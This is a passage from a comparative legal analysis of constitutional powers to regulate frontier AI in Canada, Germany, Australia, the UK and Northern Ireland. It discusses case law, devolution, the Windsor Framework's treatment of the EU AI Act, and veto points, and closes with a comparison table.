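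The provinces would keep wide powers over AI. They regulate most employers, professions, hospitals and universities, and Ontario passed a law in 2024 on how its public bodies use AI. If a valid federal law conflicts with a provincial one, the federal law prevails.

### Germany: when is a federal law necessary?

In Germany the 16 states, called *Länder*, may legislate unless the Basic Law, the German constitution, gives the power to the federation. Article 74 lists the subjects they share with the federation, including "the law relating to economic matters", which covers industry, trade and energy and would be the natural basis for rules on AI companies. Under Article 72(1), the *Länder* may legislate on a shared subject only as long as, and to the extent that, the federation has not.

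For economic law and several other subjects, Article 72(2) also requires a federal law to be necessary in the national interest, either to create equivalent living conditions across the country or to maintain legal or economic unity. This condition resembles the EU's principle of subsidiarity, but judges apply it more strictly. The Federal Constitutional Court had long left the question of necessity mostly to politicians. After a 1994 amendment tightened the condition, the court announced in a 2002 case on training for geriatric nurses that it would examine necessity in full.

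The court has since struck down federal laws for failing this test. In 2015, after a challenge by the city-state of Hamburg, it annulled an allowance of €150 a month for parents who did not send their small children to a publicly funded nursery. The federal government argued that only some *Länder* paid such an allowance, but the judges unanimously held that this difference didn't make a federal law necessary.

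The federation would have a stronger case for an AI law than for a family allowance, because differing AI rules would threaten economic unity much more. If Bavaria required safety checks before a training run and Brandenburg did not, developers could move to Brandenburg, and companies working in several *Länder* would face conflicting rules. The federation could also rely on its power over criminal law, to which the necessity condition does not apply.

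Research not intended for commercial use is again the difficult case, because the *Länder* run the public universities and the federal power over research covers only its promotion, mainly through funding. Germany has solved this kind of problem before by amending its constitution, the Basic Law. It expressly gives the federation power over nuclear energy and, since 1994, over the analysis and modification of genetic information. In 2010 the constitutional court upheld the federal genetic engineering law against a challenge from Saxony-Anhalt. An amendment for AI would need two thirds of the votes in both the Bundestag (the federal parliament) and the Bundesrat (where the governments of the *Länder* sit).

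As an EU member, Germany can use these powers only where the AI Act leaves room. The federal government's 2025 draft law to implement the Act made a federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the main supervisor. No known German bill would add safety duties for frontier developers.

#### What stays with the *Länder*

Besides universities, the *Länder* control most policing, schools and the media. In 1961 the constitutional court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from setting up a federal television company because broadcasting belonged to the *Länder*, which now regulate it through treaties with each other. Their Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, requires search engines and social networks to explain the main criteria they use to select and rank content, and requires labels on automated social media accounts. A chatbot that selects and summarises the news could come under similar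 rules, even though the company that trained its model is accountable to the EU for the model's safety.

A treaty among all the German states (*Länder*) needs the approval of all 16. In December 2020 Saxony-Anhalt alone blocked an 86-cent increase in the monthly broadcasting fee, until the constitutional court ordered the increase the following year.

The *Länder* have less power to stop a federal law. The Bundesrat must consent to some laws, including many that tell *Länder* authorities how to carry them out. It can only object to other laws, and the Bundestag can override its objection. The government could probably avoid needing consent by giving AI licensing to a federal agency.

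### Australia: regulate the company, or sign a treaty

Australia's federal Parliament, like the US Congress, has only the powers its constitution lists. Section 51(xx) lets it legislate on foreign corporations and on trading or financial corporations formed in Australia.

The High Court read this power very broadly in the *Work Choices* case of 2006. The federal government had moved most private sector workers into a national employment system. It relied on its power over corporations because most employers are corporations and an older power over employment covered only industrial disputes extending beyond one state. The states sued and lost by five votes to two. The majority held that Parliament can regulate a corporation's activities and business relationships, including those with its employees. The dissenting judges objected that the ruling would let Parliament enter many fields that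 the constitution left to the states.

Under this ruling, Parliament could require any such corporation to obtain a licence before training a large model. OpenAI and Anthropic would be covered as foreign corporations. An Australian developer would be covered if trading is a substantial part of its activity, even if it never sold the model. Many universities would probably be covered too, because they sell courses and services, and a federal court treated one as a trading corporation in 2001. Government departments and private individuals would not be covered. This is a much easier route to a training licence than Article 114, because the power depends on who trains the model, not on what happens to it afterwards.

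The external affairs power in section 51(xxix) could fill the remaining gap. In the early 1980s Tasmania planned a hydroelectric dam in a wilderness on the World Heritage List. The federal government had no general power over the environment, but Australia had joined the World Heritage Convention. Parliament passed a law to protect the area, and in the *Tasmanian Dam* case in 1983 the High Court voted four to three to uphold the law's main prohibitions on building the dam.

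Under the ruling, a treaty can give Parliament power over a subject it could not otherwise regulate. The federal government can sign and ratify treaties without the states' agreement. If Australia joined a treaty limiting training runs, Parliament could apply the limit to everyone in the country, including individuals and state laboratories. The law would have to be a reasonable way of carrying out the treaty, and the treaty would have to be specific enough to show what governments should do. A promise to "promote safe AI" would probably be too vague.

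Critics call this a way for the federal government to enlarge its own powers by negotiating abroad. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, rejected the same idea for Canada in 1937. It struck down three federal laws that carried out international agreements on wages and working hours, because those subjects belonged to the provinces. If Canada signed a treaty on AI training, Parliament would still need one of its own powers to enforce it, and the EU would be in the same position.

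Australian states can legislate on almost anything, but a state law has no effect where it is inconsistent with a valid federal one. The High Court does not let the federal Parliament impair a state's ability to function as a government. The federal government proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI in 2024, but the AI plan it published in December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws. There is no known federal bill on frontier developers.

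### The United Kingdom: Westminster and the devolved legislatures

The UK Parliament can legislate for the whole country on any subject, so it needs no listed power to pass a law on frontier AI. Courts cannot strike down its acts. By convention, it does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the consent of the legislature concerned, but the Supreme Court held in 2017 that courts cannot enforce this convention.

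In the United Kingdom, the limits on lawmaking power apply to the devolved legislatures. The Scottish Parliament may not pass laws that relate to matters reserved to Westminster, which include national security, data protection, product safety and internet services. AI is not on the list, so a court would have to decide which reserved matter, if any, a Scottish AI law related to. The court would look mainly at the law's purpose, in light of its effects.

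In 2010 Scotland banned cigarette vending machines and the open display of tobacco in shops. In the leading case on devolved powers, Imperial Tobacco argued that the ban concerned the sale of goods to consumers and product safety, both reserved to Westminster. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2012 because the ban's purpose was to reduce smoking and so improve public health. By analogy, Scotland might defend a licence for large training runs as a public safety measure. Scotland would have little chance of defending a licence for selling models, which would look like regulation of products or internet services. Westminster could override either law, and the UK government can sometimes block a Scottish bill that affects reserved law, as it did with a bill on gender recognition in 2023.

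#### What the Internal Market Act adds

The United Kingdom Internal Market Act 2020 weakens devolved rules without taking away the power to make them. If companies may lawfully sell a product in England, they can generally sell it in Scotland and Wales too, even if it does not meet Scottish or Welsh standards. For many services, a provider with a permit in one part of the country does not need another to offer the same service elsewhere in the country.

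In 2023, Scotland needed an exemption from the 2020 Act to charge a deposit on drinks containers, including glass bottles. The UK government would grant one only if the scheme left out glass. Scotland then postponed the scheme.

If Scotland set safety standards for robots with built-in AI, a manufacturer could ignore them for robots that were lawful in England. The Act would have less effect on a Scottish licence requirement for training AI, because a developer working in a Scottish data centre is not bringing in a product from elsewhere. Like Article 114 in the EU, the Act helps products circulate, but it does so without first setting a common standard.

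The UK government promised in July 2024 to work on legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. It is not known to have introduced a bill.

### Does the AI Act apply in Northern Ireland?

Only part of the EU AI Act applies in Northern Ireland, and hardly any of that part concerns frontier models. Under the Windsor Framework, the UK-EU agreement on trade after Brexit, Northern Ireland follows many EU rules on goods to avoid customs checks at the land border with Ireland. Amendments to EU laws already listed in the framework normally apply automatically, but a new law needs a decision by the Joint Committee, where the UK and the EU each have a veto.

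In April 2025, the EU's governments approved a draft decision, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (2025), that would add the AI Act to the list only as far as it sets conditions for placing products on the market or putting them into service. A few of the Act's closing articles already applied because they amended other laws on the list. Officials from both sides finished discussing the Act's implications in May 2026, according to the UK Government's *Joint Statement following the meeting of the Specialised Committee* (2026). The Joint Committee adopted a decision on AI on 10 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Joint Statement on the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee, 10 November 2026* (2026). The committee left the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, for later.

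The UK government interprets the result narrowly. The News International's *EU AI rules to apply in Northern Ireland* quotes its statement that the Act applies only where an AI system is "closely integrated with a tangible physical product" on the Northern Irish market. The government's examples include a toy that uses AI to encourage children to do dangerous things. UA.News' *Northern Ireland to apply separate EU AI rules*, citing the BBC, adds the example of a smart speaker with a voice assistant. On this reading, the Act does not cover businesses that use online or downloadable AI tools, nor does it cover the tools' developers merely because customers in Northern Ireland use them.

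On this reading, a developer that sells access to a frontier model over the internet has duties under the AI Act in Dublin but not in Belfast. If a manufacturer builds the model into a smart speaker, the speaker has to comply, but the Act's separate duties on the model's developer are not obviously conditions for selling it. The dispute would rarely matter in practice, since almost any such developer also sells in the EU and must follow the Act there.

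#### Who can stop EU rules there?

The Northern Ireland Assembly has a say in two situations, one of which is the addition of a new EU law. The UK may normally agree to this in the Joint Committee only if the Assembly has passed an "applicability motion" with support from both unionists and nationalists. The Assembly's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* lists two exceptions: exceptional circumstances, and laws that would not create a new regulatory border between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. The UK minister responsible, Hamish Falconer, said adding the AI rules would create no such border. If he is right, the government did not need the Assembly's approval. Opponents could answer that a toy maker in Leeds must now meet EU requirements to sell in Belfast that it does not have to meet to sell in Leeds.

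Thirty of the Assembly's 90 members can trigger the Stormont Brake against an amendment to a law on the list. If the UK government accepts that they have met the conditions, it notifies the EU. Two weeks later, the amended version stops applying in Northern Ireland, while the older version stays in force. The conditions are strict, and in January 2025 the government refused a request from unionist members to use the brake against new EU rules on chemical labels. An Assembly committee has examined the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, but there is no known use of the brake against them.

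Northern Ireland's government can still decide how public bodies use AI. It has consulted on a draft strategy that deals mainly with the public sector, according to Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence In Northern Ireland* (2026).

### The six systems compared

The last column of the table covers vetoes within the legislative process. Courts can also strike down a central law for exceeding its powers in every system except the United Kingdom.

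| System | Source of power for a frontier AI law | Test for central action | What the lower level keeps | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mainly Article 114 TFEU | The law must remove likely obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition, and respect subsidiarity and proportionality | National security, and whatever EU law does not cover, including most research | The Parliament or a blocking minority of states; any single state under Article 352 |
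| United States | Commerce Clause | The activity must substantially affect commerce between states | General power over health, safety and welfare, unless federal law displaces it | Either chamber, 41 senators or the president; no state government |
| Canada | Trade, criminal law or national concern | Depends on the power; national concern requires a distinct matter that provinces cannot handle | Most contracts, professions, hospitals and universities | Either federal chamber; no province |
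| Germany | Economic law (Article 74 of the Basic Law) | A federal law must be necessary for equivalent living conditions or legal or economic unity | Media, universities, schools, most policing, and shared subjects the federation has not regulated | The Bundestag; the Bundesrat for laws that need its consent; no single *Land* |
| Australia | Corporations power; external affairs power | The law must regulate a qualifying corporation or reasonably carry out a treaty | Anything not inconsistent with federal law | Either federal chamber; no state |
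| United Kingdom | Westminster's general power to legislate | None that courts enforce; by convention, consent on devolved matters | Matters not reserved to Westminster, subject to the Internal Market Act | The House of Commons; the House of Lords can usually only delay; no devolved legislature |
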